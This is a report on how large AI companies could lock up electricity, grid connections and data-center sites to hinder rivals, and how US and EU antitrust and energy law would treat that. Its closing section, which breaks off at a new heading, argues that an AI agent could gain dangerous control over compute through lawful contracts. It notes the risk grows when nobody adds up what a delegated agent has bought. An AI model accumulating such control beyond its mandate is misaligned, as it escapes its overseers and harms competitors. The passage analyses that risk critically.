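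*Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (Salop 2005) analyzes two motives for buying an excess of an input. ("Power buyers" here are buyers with market power in any industry.) A company may bid up the input's price until competing buyers close down, so that it can later buy the input cheaply. Or it may bid up the price so that its rivals produce less and it can charge its own customers more, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. A hyperscaler is more likely to have the second motive, since it would gain little from cheaper electricity and much more from customers who cannot find computing elsewhere. *Anticompetitive Overbuying* (Salop 2006) points out that this strategy works even if no rival goes out of business.

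The aluminum maker Alcoa got power companies to promise not to supply its competitors, as Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley recount in *Naked Exclusion* (1991). In 1986 Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop argued that a company could also raise its rivals' costs by tying up suppliers with long-term contracts. These contracts can protect the company from the price increase they cause. In one of Salop's examples, when the market price of ore rises, an aluminum company that produces half of its own ore pays the higher price on only the other half, while its rivals pay it on all of their ore.

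Liebeler, a law professor, criticized Krattenmaker and Salop for giving too little weight to the economic benefits of such contracts. His criticism matters for electricity because a contract that reserves a plant's output may also fund the plant's expansion. For example, Google's contract for 890 MW of uprates (capacity increases at existing plants) takes no existing output from other buyers.

Raising rivals' costs also has little effect when the input is a small part of what they spend. Salop notes that doubling the price of spark plugs would hardly change the price of a car. Electricity is a larger expense than that for AI, but still a minor one. The server manufacturer Foxconn estimates that depreciation of the hardware in a new AI data center costs about six times as much as its electricity, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.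 Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise their combined cost by about 14%, which a well-funded company could survive. So overbuying threatens AI companies mainly when it leaves them without power for a time.

### The Chicago objection

Aaron Director and Edward Levi, who began the Chicago School's attack on this kind of theory, argued in 1956 that exclusion costs too much to be profitable. Suppose a monopolist asks its customers to sign a contract not to buy from a new competitor. The monopolist would gain $10 from each customer who signed, but each customer would lose $14 by giving up the competitor's lower price. The customer loses more than the monopolist gains because a high price also makes the customer buy less. No payment can satisfy both, so the customer refuses. Richard Posner and Robert Bork later concluded that antitrust law should ignore such contracts.

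Similarly, if a hyperscaler offers a power plant's owner $80 per MWh and a rival offers $200, the owner will turn the rival away only if someone makes up the difference. For 1,000 MW, that comes to $1.05 billion a year. The hyperscaler will pay it only if it gains more from keeping the rival out than the rival would gain from getting in.

A hyperscaler can outbid a rival for power because competition reduces the companies' combined profit. Suppose the hyperscaler would earn $10 billion a year alone in a market, but only $6 billion alongside a rival that earns $3 billion. The hyperscaler would pay up to $4 billion a year to keep the rival out, and the rival could offer at most $3 billion a year for the power.

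The result changes if several companies are already in the market. If three hyperscalers split the $4 billion gain equally, each would get about $1.33 billion, and none would outbid the rival alone. Each would prefer to let another pay for the exclusion. The AI industry looks more like this case, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all build data centers at huge scale and could serve the customers a smaller company lost.

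### Damages that a newcomer has to pay

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1987) answered the Chicago objection with a model in which a new seller provides the money. As Landeo and Spier (2012) explain in *It Takes Three to Tango*, the existing seller and a customer sign a contract that makes the customer pay damages if it switches to a new seller. The new seller then has to lower its price enough to cover those damages, so the two signers capture part of its profit. Because they don't know the new seller's costs when they sign, they may set the damages too high and keep out a seller more efficient than the existing one.

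The same reasoning applies with the buyer and seller reversed. Suppose a plant owner sells energy to a hyperscaler for $80 per MWh and owes it damages for any energy diverted to someone else. The hyperscaler could replace that energy for $110 per MWh. A startup may later want the energy, and both parties to the contract think it equally likely that the startup can pay $150 or $250.

With damages of $70, the owner would sell to the startup for $150. Either kind of startup could afford this, and the two signers would gain $40 between them. With damages of $170, the price would be $250. The startup could pay that only half the time, but the signers would gain $140 when it did, or $70 on average, so they choose the higher damages. A startup that can pay only $150 then goes without energy that the hyperscaler could have replaced for $110.

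In this example, the startup loses out because the two signers gamble on getting a higher price. The hyperscaler does not need to harm the startup and may not even compete with it.

The gamble is less attractive if the two parties can change the contract later. Once they learned that the startup could pay only $150, they would both gain by reducing the damages and sharing the proceeds. *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) shows that Aghion and Bolton's result disappears when the parties can renegotiate, but returns if the model also includes investment. Contracts that pay for uprates and restarts involve a lot of investment, so renegotiation may not always protect newcomers to the power market.

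*Efficient Exclusion* (2010) also objects that Aghion and Bolton assumed a single potential newcomer. Many companies may be considering whether to enter, and each has to spend money to do so. If they expect damages to take their profit, fewer will enter, and the signers will collect less. A plant owner that wants several AI companies bidding for its output therefore has a reason to keep damages low.

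Landeo and Spier tested the theory in an experiment with Yale students, who played sellers, buyers and entrants for money. Low damages were more common when the seller and buyer could renegotiate, and exclusion was less common when the buyer and entrant could talk. Such experiments are useful because companies negotiate these contracts in private, including in the electricity market.

### Sellers who cannot coordinate

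Rasmusen and colleagues answered the Chicago School differently. They argued that a company may not have to compensate everyone who signs, because each signer's loss depends on whether the others sign.

Suppose ten plant owners in a region each have 100 MW to sell, and a rival's data center is worth building only if it can get at least 500 MW. If a hyperscaler signs six of the owners, the other four can offer only 400 MW and the rival won't build. An owner who expects six others to sign loses nothing by signing, because the rival won't build either way. If every owner expects this, they will all sign for almost nothing, although they would have earned more by refusing together.

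Exclusion can be even easier if the monopolist publicly asks sellers or customers one at a time. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist would gain $10 from each of 100 customers, each customer would lose $14 by signing, and the monopolist needs 90 signatures. Paying all 90 would cost $1,260, more than the total gain of $1,000. But once 70 have signed, the monopolist needs only 20 more, and it would pay them $14 each, or $280, to secure $300 from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 know that a refusal by any one of them would not stop the plan, so they sign for nothing. The first 70 can work this out too, so they also sign for nothing.

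Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) refined the theory by asking whether the company has to offer every seller the same terms. If it must, exclusion depends on the signers failing to coordinate. If it can vary the terms, it can pay some sellers well and leave the rest with nobody to sell to. In the power example, the hyperscaler has to compensate only six of the ten owners. Confidential contracts make this easier, because no owner can see what the others received.

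A rival could respond by offering all ten owners a contract that takes effect once five accept. Owners could also talk to one another. In an experiment also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) found that exclusive contracts were less effective when buyers could communicate, even though nothing they said was binding.

The theory fits large power plants poorly. Constellation's reactors alone produce about 21,000 MW on average, so one seller could supply a 500 MW data center without anyone else's cooperation. The theory fits better where a developer needs to combine land, rights of way and small power projects from many owners who don't know one another.

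Evidence from real markets is also thin. In their reply to Segal and Whinston, again titled *Naked Exclusion* (2000), Rasmusen and colleagues agreed with the Chicago School that exclusion is normally unprofitable. They added that the facts of the Supreme Court's leading cases on exclusive contracts did not match their own theory, and that nobody had established whether this kind of exclusion ever happens.

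### When withholding pays

Whatever the contract looks like, a company profits from withholding power only if:

gain from weaker rivals > (price increase × own use) + (contract price × power held idle) − resale income

In this formula, own use includes only power that the company buys at the market price. Salop states a similar condition, that a company whose output stays the same must be able to raise its own price by more than its average cost rises.

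Suppose a hyperscaler uses 2,000 MW in a region and holds another 1,000 MW idle under a contract at $80 per MWh. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the idle power costs $701 million. If the missing supply raises the market price by $10 per MWh, the hyperscaler also pays $175 million more for the power it uses, for a total of $876 million. If a fixed-price contract covered half of the power it uses, the total would fall to $788 million.

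If its rivals use 4,000 MW in the region, the price increase costs them $350 million. Even if the hyperscaler gained a dollar for every dollar they lost, it would still lose money. It could do better by denying a rival 1,000 MW altogether. At the price Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, that much computing capacity would bring in $11.6 billion a year. If the hyperscaler captured a quarter of this business, it would need a profit margin of about 30% on the new revenue to cover the $876 million.

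The gain lasts only until the rival finds another power source, which may take two years if it can install gas engines. The hyperscaler could then start selling the idle power, so even under a twenty-year contract it might pay about $1.4 billion for energy it didn't use.

A company can also raise a rival's costs without buying anything, by bidding up the price of a contract and then letting the rival win. Salop warns that this requires careful bidding, since a company that bids too high ends up owning the overpriced supply itself.

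### The cost of idle power and the cost of a data center

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that an AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Foxconn's 2026 estimate for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems is up to $47 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein calculated about $35 billion for the previous generation, while Nvidia's own figure was $50 billion to $60 billion. The $701 million for a year of idle power is 1.2% to 2% of these amounts.

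That comparison makes the idle power look a little too cheap, because a company builds a data center once but pays for power every year. Foxconn puts the annual electricity bill for a 1 GW site at about $1.3 billion. Depreciation at six times that amount would be $7.8 billion a year, and the idle power costs about 9% as much. For a site that runs at full power all year, Foxconn's figure works out to about $148 per MWh. At that price, 1,000 MW of idle power would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or about 17% of the depreciation.

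Any hyperscaler could easily afford even the higher amount. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and $701 million is less than 0.2% of that total. If one of them believed that withholding 1,000 MW would delay a serious competitor by a year, the cost of the electricity would not deter it.

However, the rival also cares little about the price of electricity. If it could earn the $11.6 billion a year that Nebius charges for 1,000 MW and had $7.8 billion in depreciation, it would have $3.8 billion left for power, staff and profit. It could pay more than $400 per MWh before that money ran out. A rival that had already bought its chips could pay up to about $1,300 per MWh before it would do better to leave them off, because it would bear the depreciation whether or not they ran.

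These offers make withholding power more expensive. If a rival offers $400 per MWh for the idle 1,000 MW, the hyperscaler gives up $3.5 billion a year by refusing, five times what it pays for the power. At that price, a factory might also close for a few months and sell its supply, or the owner of an old gas plant might delay its retirement. The hyperscaler would have to buy out these sellers too, or let them supply the rival.

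Withholding is therefore most likely to succeed where supply cannot grow quickly even if buyers pay more. For example, a rival that offers $1,300 per MWh may still have to wait for a substation.

### Energy is hard to hold idle, but connections are not

A company that resells its surplus power recovers some of the cost but no longer keeps rivals out. If the hyperscaler in the example sells its spare 1,000 MW into the market at $50 per MWh, it loses $30 on each MWh, or $263 million a year. The region has as much energy as before, and a rival with a grid connection can buy some of it through its own supplier.

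Selling only to companies that don't compete with the hyperscaler would not help keep the rival out. A steelworks that bought the 1,000 MW would buy that much less from the market, leaving other energy for the rival. An ordinary nuclear contract does not let the buyer cut a plant's output, so the $701 million case would rarely arise with a reactor.

If a rule required each data center to bring its own capacity, the hyperscaler could sell its spare capacity to the steelworks and refuse to sell to the rival. PJM has no such rule now, and its auction results show little sign that contracts have removed plants from the common pool.

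Unused capacity on a grid connection doesn't return to the market the way unused energy does. The utility has set aside room on its lines and in its substations for a customer that may arrive later, and unless it takes that room back, others have to wait for new equipment. The table gives rough costs of holding 1,000 MW of each kind of supply for a year. The site cost is based on the price Amazon paid for its Susquehanna campus, scaled up from the planned 960 MW.

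| What the company holds | Assumption | Cost per year | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from a plant kept idle | $80 per MWh | $701 million | Less energy and higher prices |
| Energy resold to the market | Bought at $80, sold at $50 | $263 million | None |
| Unsold capacity | $325 per MW per day forgone | $119 million | Severe if they must bring their own |
| A site | $677 million, financed at 8% | $54 million | Severe if few other sites can connect soon |

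Holding the site is by far the cheapest way to keep rivals out. It costs more if the utility charges for an unused connection. At the illustrative transmission rate of $100,000 per MW a year, a charge on the full 1,000 MW would add $100 million annually. The holder could still afford that, so a deadline for using the connection or giving it up would protect rivals better than a fee.

An unused connection does not prove that its holder wants to exclude anyone. Salop calls it warehousing when a company buys more of an input than it uses and disposes of the rest. He says this raises suspicion but lists innocent reasons for buying extra, such as plans to grow, protection against shortages and mistaken forecasts. All of these apply to data centers, which fill up over several years and have to order power long before they need it. A hyperscaler that reserves 1,000 MW and uses 300 MW in its first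 year may be expanding on schedule, although its reservation still delays a rival waiting for the same substation.

### One region at a time

This kind of control can be hard to see in national totals. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to need 148 GW in 2030, and a 1,000 MW connection is 0.7% of that. But if the utilities in one region can connect only 2,000 MW of new demand in the next three years, the same connection is half of what is available there. A company that held all 2,000 MW, or 1.4% of the projected national demand, could keep large newcomers off that region's grid for three years.

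The profit condition therefore has to use local figures for supply and prices. The gain from weaker rivals is harder to tie to one region, because companies buy power locally but sell computing nationally or worldwide. Salop describes a meatpacker that outbids smaller packers for cattle near one of its plants. If beef sells in a world market, packers elsewhere make up for the lost output and the price of beef stays the same. Similarly, an AI company that cannot connect in Virginia may train its models in Texas, in which case a hyperscaler that had shut rivals out of Virginia would gain very little.

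A rival is more vulnerable if it cannot move. It may already have a building in the region, serve users who need fast responses, or have promised computing at a particular site, as Nebius has in New Jersey. For such a company, a three-year wait for one substation could mean losing its main customer. A hyperscaler might also buy sites it has no use for, just because a rival depends on that region. Salop calls buying an input that only competitors use "naked overbuying."

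To keep rivals out of the whole country, a company would have to buy up sites in many regions at once. If there were ten regions like the one above, it would need sites for 20,000 MW. At the price of Amazon's campus, they would cost about $13.5 billion, or $1.1 billion a year to finance. A hyperscaler could afford that too, but landowners and developers would ask for more as sites ran out, and other hyperscalers would bid for those that remained. Rivals could also turn to on-site gas, which the company could not block by buying grid connections. These obstacles are much weaker in a single region with few sites and slow permits for gas plants.

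## What antitrust and energy law allow

In the United States, a company can usually contract for a power plant's output for twenty years legally. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle only when such contracts cover a large share of a market, and most federal duties in electricity fall on sellers, not buyers. European regulators have set stricter limits on long-term energy contracts, but they applied them to dominant suppliers. How antitrust law would treat deals for grid connections and sites is harder to predict, because a court could define those markets much more narrowly.

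### Tampa Electric's coal contract

In 1955 Tampa Electric, a Florida utility, agreed to buy all the coal for the first two units of a new power plant from one supplier for 20 years. Shortly before the first delivery in 1957, the supplier refused to deliver, saying the contract violated antitrust law. Tampa Electric then had to pay another company up to $8.80 a ton, compared with the contract's minimum price of $6.40, and it sued to enforce the contract.

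The supplier relied on section 3 of the Clayton Act, which bars a seller from requiring a buyer not to use competitors' goods if this may substantially lessen competition. Two lower courts agreed that the contract was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co* (1961) reversed them and set out how to judge such a contract. A court has to:

- identify the product;
- work out the area in which sellers compete and to which buyers can practicably turn for supplies;
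- decide whether the contract closes off a substantial share of that market to competitors.

To decide whether a contract closes a substantial share of the market to competitors, a court weighs the relative strength of the parties, the contract's share of total sales, and its probable effects now and later. The contract's dollar value, about $128 million in *Tampa Electric*, matters little by itself.

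The second step decided the case. The lower courts had compared the contract with the 700,000 tons of coal that peninsular Florida used in a year, which was less than Tampa Electric alone expected to buy. The contract would have covered 18% of a market made up of Florida and Georgia. The U.S. Supreme Court instead chose the area where about 700 producers, from Pennsylvania to Alabama, mined and sold suitable coal. They sold about 290 million tons a year on the open market, and Tampa Electric's maximum of 2.25 million tons was 0.77% of that.

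The Court also found that long contracts can assure the buyer of supply, protect the seller from price swings, and give a utility the steady fuel it needs to serve the public. A hyperscaler can argue the first two benefits, but it has no comparable duty to serve everyone in its area.

The case also made it harder for a seller to use antitrust law to escape a bad bargain. A plant owner that agreed to sell energy for $80 per MWh might want to get out of the contract if the market price rises to $120.

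### The same contract in four markets

Amazon's contract for up to 1,920 MW from Susquehanna shows how much the result depends on the market a court chooses.

| Possible market | Size (MW) | Amazon's share |
|---|---|---|
| Talen's share of Susquehanna | 2,200 | 87% |
| Nuclear capacity in PJM | 30,678 | 6% |
| US nuclear fleet | 97,000 | 2% |
| All capacity in PJM's auction for 2028/29 | About 138,000 | 1.4% |

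The last figure is the auction's total cost, $16.4 billion, divided by its price. The two PJM shares are slightly too high because PJM counts plants at less than their full size.

A data center on the grid can use power from any plant that can deliver to it, so a court would probably start with the whole PJM market or with a smaller area cut off by congested lines. Even if a court added up all the nuclear contracts hyperscalers have announced in PJM, they would cover only about 4% of the capacity in the auction. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court said plaintiffs usually need to show that the contracts cover roughly 40% to 50% of the market, although it accepted that a monopolist's contracts can be illegal below that level.

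Courts can also consider the combined effect of similar contracts used by many companies. In *Tampa Electric*, the Supreme Court distinguished an earlier case in which Standard Oil had exclusive contracts with 16% of the gasoline stations in seven western states. The whole industry in those states relied on similar contracts, which made it harder for newcomers to find outlets. Hyperscalers' contracts could raise the same concern if together they came to cover most of the available supply in a region, even if each company's share is modest.

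A company could hold a much larger share of a market for grid connections or sites. If, as in the earlier example, a region can connect only 2,000 MW in three years, a company holding 1,000 MW would have half the supply. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Tampa Electric* that the market doesn't have to be national if buyers cannot practically look elsewhere.

The company would answer that its rivals could install gas engines or build in another state. If on-site plants could supply another 2,000 MW in the same period, the company's share would fall to 25%. A rival with a finished building and no air permit would have a better case than one still choosing where to build. The rival would also have to show harm to competition in computing, which is sold far beyond the region where power is scarce.

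### Promises not to supply a rival

If a hyperscaler made a power plant's owner promise not to supply other AI companies, the promise would fall under the Sherman Act. Section 1 of that act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans monopolization and attempts at it. Section 3 of the Clayton Act would not apply because it covers conditions that a seller imposes on a buyer, and here the hyperscaler is the buyer.

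The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, warns that exclusive supply contracts can violate section 2 of the Sherman Act when a buyer with a monopoly uses them to keep inputs from a newcomer. The risk rises with the length of the contract and the number of suppliers it covers, and falls if many other suppliers remain available. The FTC once charged a large drug company with raising its competitors' costs by obtaining exclusive licenses for a critical ingredient.

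Regulators may also investigate a buyer that does not control an essential ingredient. In 2011 the distributor Pool Corporation accepted an FTC order to remove manufacturer agreement terms that could keep new distributors out of the market, according to Morgan Lewis' *Murky Waters* (2011).

Under an ordinary power purchase agreement, if a hyperscaler buys 500 MW from a 2,000 MW plant, the owner can sell the other 1,500 MW to anyone. If the contract also bars the owner from selling that remainder to AI companies, the hyperscaler is paying to exclude its rivals as well as for its own supply. A contract with that restriction would be much harder to defend, but a court would still ask how much of the market it covered.

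US law more readily allows a company to refuse to share what it has. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. One important exception comes from the power industry. Otter Tail Power controlled the transmission lines into many towns in the upper Midwest and refused to carry power to towns that wanted to replace it with their own utilities. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal monopolization and that the Federal Power Act did not exempt the company from antitrust law.

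Unlike Otter Tail, a hyperscaler with one large grid connection does not control the lines its rivals need. A company that held all the available substation capacity in a region would be closer to Otter Tail's position. But utilities run the substations, so a court or regulator might order the utility to reallocate unused capacity before forcing a customer to share.

### Outbidding rivals for an input

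A company can also hurt its rivals by paying more than they can afford. The sawmill Ross-Simmons accused the timber company Weyerhaeuser of driving it out of business by bidding up the price of logs. By 2001 Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in the Pacific Northwest, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.*

The trial judge told the jury it could find Weyerhaeuser liable if the company had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep the sawmill Ross-Simmons from getting logs at a fair price (Park, Rooney and Sarola, *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons*, 2007). The jury ruled for Ross-Simmons, and the court tripled the damages, bringing the judgment to $79 million (Mondaq, *Supreme Court Decides Predatory Bidding Case*).

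In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court threw out the verdict and set two conditions for such claims. The plaintiff must show that the high bids caused the buyer to sell its own product below cost, and that the buyer has a dangerous probability of recovering its losses through monopsony power, a dominant buyer's ability to push down the price it pays. Ross-Simmons conceded that it had not met this standard.

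The Court was worried about punishing healthy competition. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that companies may have a "multitude" of legitimate reasons to bid high, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Limits Antitrust Suits*. *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Important Antitrust Case on Predatory Buying Practices*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, gives rising consumer demand and protection against future price increases as examples. Both are also plausible reasons for an AI company to buy large amounts of power.

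A rival would find it very hard to meet either condition in a dispute about electricity. A company selling computing at the price Microsoft is paying Nebius could pay more than $400 per MWh for electricity and still cover its depreciation. A hyperscaler could therefore bid very high for power without selling computing at a loss, before counting staff and other costs.

A hyperscaler would also be unlikely to recover its spending through cheaper electricity later, because households, factories and utilities would still compete for the power after an AI rival had left the market. It would more likely profit by raising its rivals' costs and charging its own customers more. The Court's second condition fits this strategy poorly because it requires recovery in the market for the input.

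A rival might avoid the test by challenging exclusive terms instead of high bids. It could also argue that the hyperscaler never intended to use the power it bought, which would weaken the usual reasons for bidding high. But the jury instruction in *Weyerhaeuser* mentioned buying too many logs as well as paying too much for them, so a court might apply the same test to excess purchases as to high bids.

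### The European limits on Distrigas and EDF

European regulators have intervened at lower levels of foreclosure. Distrigas, Belgium's former gas monopoly, still supplied 55% to 65% of the industrial market in 2004. Most customers bought from only one supplier, so competitors could compete for them only when a contract expired. At the start of 2005, Distrigas's existing contracts tied up 35% to 45% of the market for a year or more.

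The European Commission made Distrigas's offer to change its contracts legally binding (*Commission Decision*, 2007). It later did the same for EDF, France's state-controlled power company, covering its sales to industrial sites that use at least 7 GWh a year (*Commission Decision*, 2010). A data center drawing a steady 0.8 MW uses just that much.

| Term | Distrigas (gas) | EDF (electricity) |
|---|---|---|
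| Volume returned to the market each year | At least 65%, and 70% on average | At least 60%, and 65% on average |
| Longest new contract | 5 years, or 2 for resellers | 5 years, unless the customer can leave free of charge every 5 years |
| Limits on resale | Removed | Removed |
| Period | 4 years | 10 years |
| Early release | Market share of 40% or less, or a lead of less than 20% over the nearest competitor | Market share of 40% or less for two years |

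Gas or electricity "returns to the market" when a contract expires or the customer can leave without penalty, so that other suppliers can compete for the sale. For Distrigas, a contract lasting *n* years counts as returning 1/*n* of its annual volume each year. The company could return 70% of its gas to the market each year by selling 40% under one-year contracts and 60% under two-year contracts (40 + 60/2 = 70).

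Twenty-year contracts use up this allowance quickly. If Constellation used 20-year contracts for the 45% of output it expects to commit long-term by 2032 and one-year contracts for the rest, about 57% of its output would return to the market each year (55 + 45/20), which is below both companies' minimums. The 20-year contracts would also be four times as long as the limit.

Constellation, however, would probably escape such limits, because they applied only to dominant suppliers. Its reactors produce 21,000 MW on average, equal to about 15% of the capacity in PJM's auction. The gas plants it acquired with Calpine would raise that share, but some of Constellation's plants are outside PJM.

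The European Commission considered both the volume and the length of the contracts because a supplier could get around either limit alone. For example, a supplier could meet the volume requirement by selling to most customers for a year and locking in the most valuable ones for twenty. Some of EDF's competitors wanted a three-year limit, while some industrial customers liked longer contracts because they made costs more predictable. The Commission kept the limit at five years and noted that customers could still sign longer contracts with suppliers that were not dominant.

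Distrigas's limits did not cover gas for new power plants above 10 MW. The European Commission reasoned that investors might not build such plants without predictable prices and a secure supply. Applied in the United States, the same distinction would favor Google's contract for 890 MW of uprates over a contract for existing output, though in Google's case the new capacity is added by the plants selling the energy, not by the customer buying it.

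Neither decision found that the supplier had broken the law. EDF disputed the charges. It could still be fined up to 10% of its yearly revenue if it broke its promises, according to Electricity Forum's *EU drops EDF antitrust charges*. Both cases concerned sellers that locked in customers, while the concern about data centers is that buyers will lock in plants. Demand in France was generally stable, so a new supplier could grow mainly by winning EDF's customers. In PJM, demand is growing and supply is short, so buyers may be shut out instead.

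### European cases about access and sites

Other European cases more closely resemble that of a hyperscaler holding scarce connections. The French gas company GDF Suez had reserved most of the long-term capacity to import gas into France through pipelines and terminals. The European Commission suspected that this kept competitors out, according to Sustainable Energy Law's *Commission accepts GDF Suez settlements* (2009). GDF Suez agreed to release some of the capacity and to keep its share below half for ten years from 2014. Enerzine reported that its share had been about two-thirds.

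A competitor could buy gas abroad but still needed pipeline or terminal capacity to bring it into France. Similarly, a company can buy energy in PJM and still have no substation. Capping any one company's share of available grid connections at 50% would matter little nationally, but it could keep one company from taking all the connections in a region.

The European Commission let EDF buy the nuclear company British Energy on conditions that covered more than power plants. EDF had to sell a site suitable for a new nuclear station and give up one of the merged company's three grid connection agreements at Hinkley Point, according to Energy XPRT's *Commission clears proposed acquisition of British Energy by EdF, subject to conditions*. The Commission thus treated sites and grid connections as assets that could limit competition even before anyone had built a plant.

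These remedies depended on a merger or on a company's large market share. A hyperscaler that buys sites one at a time may not trigger a similar review, especially if each purchase is small.

### What the Federal Power Act requires of buyers

FERC polices market power mainly by regulating sellers. A company needs FERC's permission, called market-based rate authority, to sell wholesale power at negotiated or market prices instead of prices based on cost. To get it, the seller has to show that it and its affiliates lack market power or have taken steps to limit it.

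FERC's standard screens test whether a seller has 20% or more of a market's uncommitted capacity in any season, and whether the market could meet its peak demand without that seller. In markets such as PJM, FERC generally relies on monitoring and bid limits instead of requiring the screens.

A hyperscaler that buys power only for its own data centers makes no wholesale sale, so it does not need this permission. One that resells surplus energy at wholesale does need it, and plants whose output it controls by contract can then count toward its share. Google obtained this permission in 2010. FERC therefore has more oversight of a company that resells surplus power than of one that uses all the power it buys.

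FERC also reviews acquisitions under section 203 of the Federal Power Act. Owners generally need approval to sell a regulated plant or transmission line worth more than $10 million, and some buyers that already own utilities need approval too. FERC considers the effects on competition, rates and regulation, and checks that a utility's customers will not subsidize its affiliates. It reviewed Constellation's purchase of Calpine, and the Justice Department conducted a separate antitrust review.

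A normal power purchase agreement does not transfer ownership of the plant, so it does not need section 203 approval. A company could contract for the output of five plants with no review of their combined effect, but it would need approval to buy one of them. Section 203 also does not cover buying undeveloped land or a turbine order, because neither is a regulated facility.

The ban on manipulation in section 222 applies to both buyers and sellers. It covers fraud and deception in connection with wholesale power or transmission service under FERC's jurisdiction. For example, a hyperscaler with a financial contract gains when the market price rises above the contract price. If it deliberately made losing trades to push the market price up, it could violate the ban. FERC has pursued traders for taking losses in one market to profit from positions in another.

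A company might also violate the ban on deception if it requested a grid connection for a made-up data center to keep a rival from getting transmission capacity, and its false statements affected service that FERC regulates. An honest contract for more power than the company currently needs involves no deception, even if it hurts a rival.

### The Mobile–Sierra presumption

FERC has less power to revise negotiated wholesale contracts than general rules. Under the Mobile–Sierra presumption, named after two 1956 Supreme Court decisions, FERC must assume that a price two companies freely negotiated is just and reasonable. It can change the price only if the contract seriously harms the public interest.

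In *Sierra*, Pacific Gas and Electric had agreed to sell power to another utility at a low price and later wanted to charge more. The Court ruled that an unprofitable bargain did not by itself justify a change. It pointed to more serious problems, such as a contract that threatened a utility's ability to keep serving the public, excessively burdened other customers, or was unduly discriminatory.

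Suppose a plant owner signs a 20-year wholesale contract at $80 per MWh and the market price later rises to $150. The owner cannot get a higher price just by showing that the contract has become a bad deal. In 2010 the Supreme Court confirmed that the presumption in favor of the contract price also applies when someone outside the contract challenges it, so an AI startup could not overturn the price merely because it would have paid more.

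A startup could argue that the contract discriminated against it or burdened other customers. But PJM's auction results show that new demand causes most of the price increase, so it would be hard to blame the contract. The presumption would not protect a company that obtained its contract through fraud, and it does not prevent an antitrust case.

The protection is limited, even for long contracts. Talen supplies Amazon at retail, so state law governs that sale. FERC also does not set the price in a purely financial contract, because neither party delivers power to the other. It can still change the general rules for transmission and colocation, as it did in December 2025. A hyperscaler's price may therefore be more secure than the physical arrangement that makes the contract valuable.

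### Emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary override private plans during an emergency, including one caused by a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of power plants. The Secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity and to make temporary connections. If the companies cannot agree on payment, FERC can set the terms.

An order that conflicts with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it, as he did to keep Constellation's two Eddystone units available.

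Section 202(c) orders can also apply to data centers, as the May 2026 order for PJM showed. The section's wording appears broad enough for the Secretary to order a reactor to supply the grid instead of a colocated data center during a heat wave. A long-term contract therefore cannot guarantee its holder power in every emergency.

None of this gives a rival AI company a claim on the electricity. The Energy Secretary uses the orders to prevent blackouts, and homes, hospitals and existing businesses would have a stronger claim than a data center waiting to open. At Eddystone, the orders helped the existing owner by preserving grid rights that would otherwise have expired.

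The president can also use the Defense Production Act to put contracts needed for national defense ahead of other orders. If the government considered one AI project essential, it could try to move that project up in a turbine manufacturer's schedule. This could break a private company's hold on equipment, but it could also delay every other AI company's orders.

### What a company may still do

The table applies these rules to a hyperscaler in the United States that does not already have a monopoly. Each answer could change with the facts of a case.

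| Conduct | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Buying a plant's whole output for its own use | Lawful in most cases |
| Reserving extra power or connections for planned growth | Usually lawful if it meets the utility's deadlines and describes its plans honestly |
| Outbidding a rival for power | Lawful unless a plaintiff meets the *Weyerhaeuser* test |
| Refusing to resell capacity or transfer a contract | Usually lawful |
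| Making suppliers promise not to serve rivals | Risky if the promises cover a large share of a market |
| Agreeing with other hyperscalers to divide up plants or shut out newcomers | Almost certainly illegal |
| Giving false information to hold a grid connection | Possibly illegal, and a reason for the utility to cancel |

Several hyperscalers could reserve most of a region's power without agreeing with each other, and a startup could then face a shortage that no single company had caused. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough to prove one. Each company's power contracts are agreements too, but a court would have to decide whether to judge them separately or together.

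Intent would matter more if a company held half of a region's available connections and had no plans to use them. Internal messages about blocking a competitor would help prove an attempt to monopolize, but the plaintiff would still need to show that the company was close to gaining monopoly power. Without such messages, the company could argue that the long wait for power justified reserving it early.

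Legal remedies may also arrive too late. The Supreme Court upheld Tampa Electric's contract almost four years after the supplier refused to perform. The European Commission reached its Distrigas decision more than three and a half years after its first formal charges against the company, and its EDF decision about two years and eight months after opening that case. A court can order a company to stop sooner, but only if the plaintiff first shows that it is likely to win. If a rival can install gas engines in two years, the shortage could end before an ordinary antitrust case does.

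## Whether an AI agent could use these contracts to control compute

An AI agent could buy electricity, reserve sites and grid connections, and refuse to resell any of them, all without breaking the law. This possibility leads to an argument about AI safety:

1. More compute (computing capacity) helps with many different goals, so a capable agent will probably seek it.
2. Rules against force, fraud and lawbreaking permit voluntary contracts.
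3. Enough contracts could deny others the electricity they need for compute.
4. An agent could therefore gain dangerous control over compute without breaking its rules.

The second premise is mostly right, but the first and third are weaker than they look. An agent can want more compute without wanting others to have less, and it can sign large power contracts only with money and authority that people have given it. The danger is most realistic when a large company delegates its power buying to an agent and nobody adds up what the agent has bought.

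### Why an agent might seek compute

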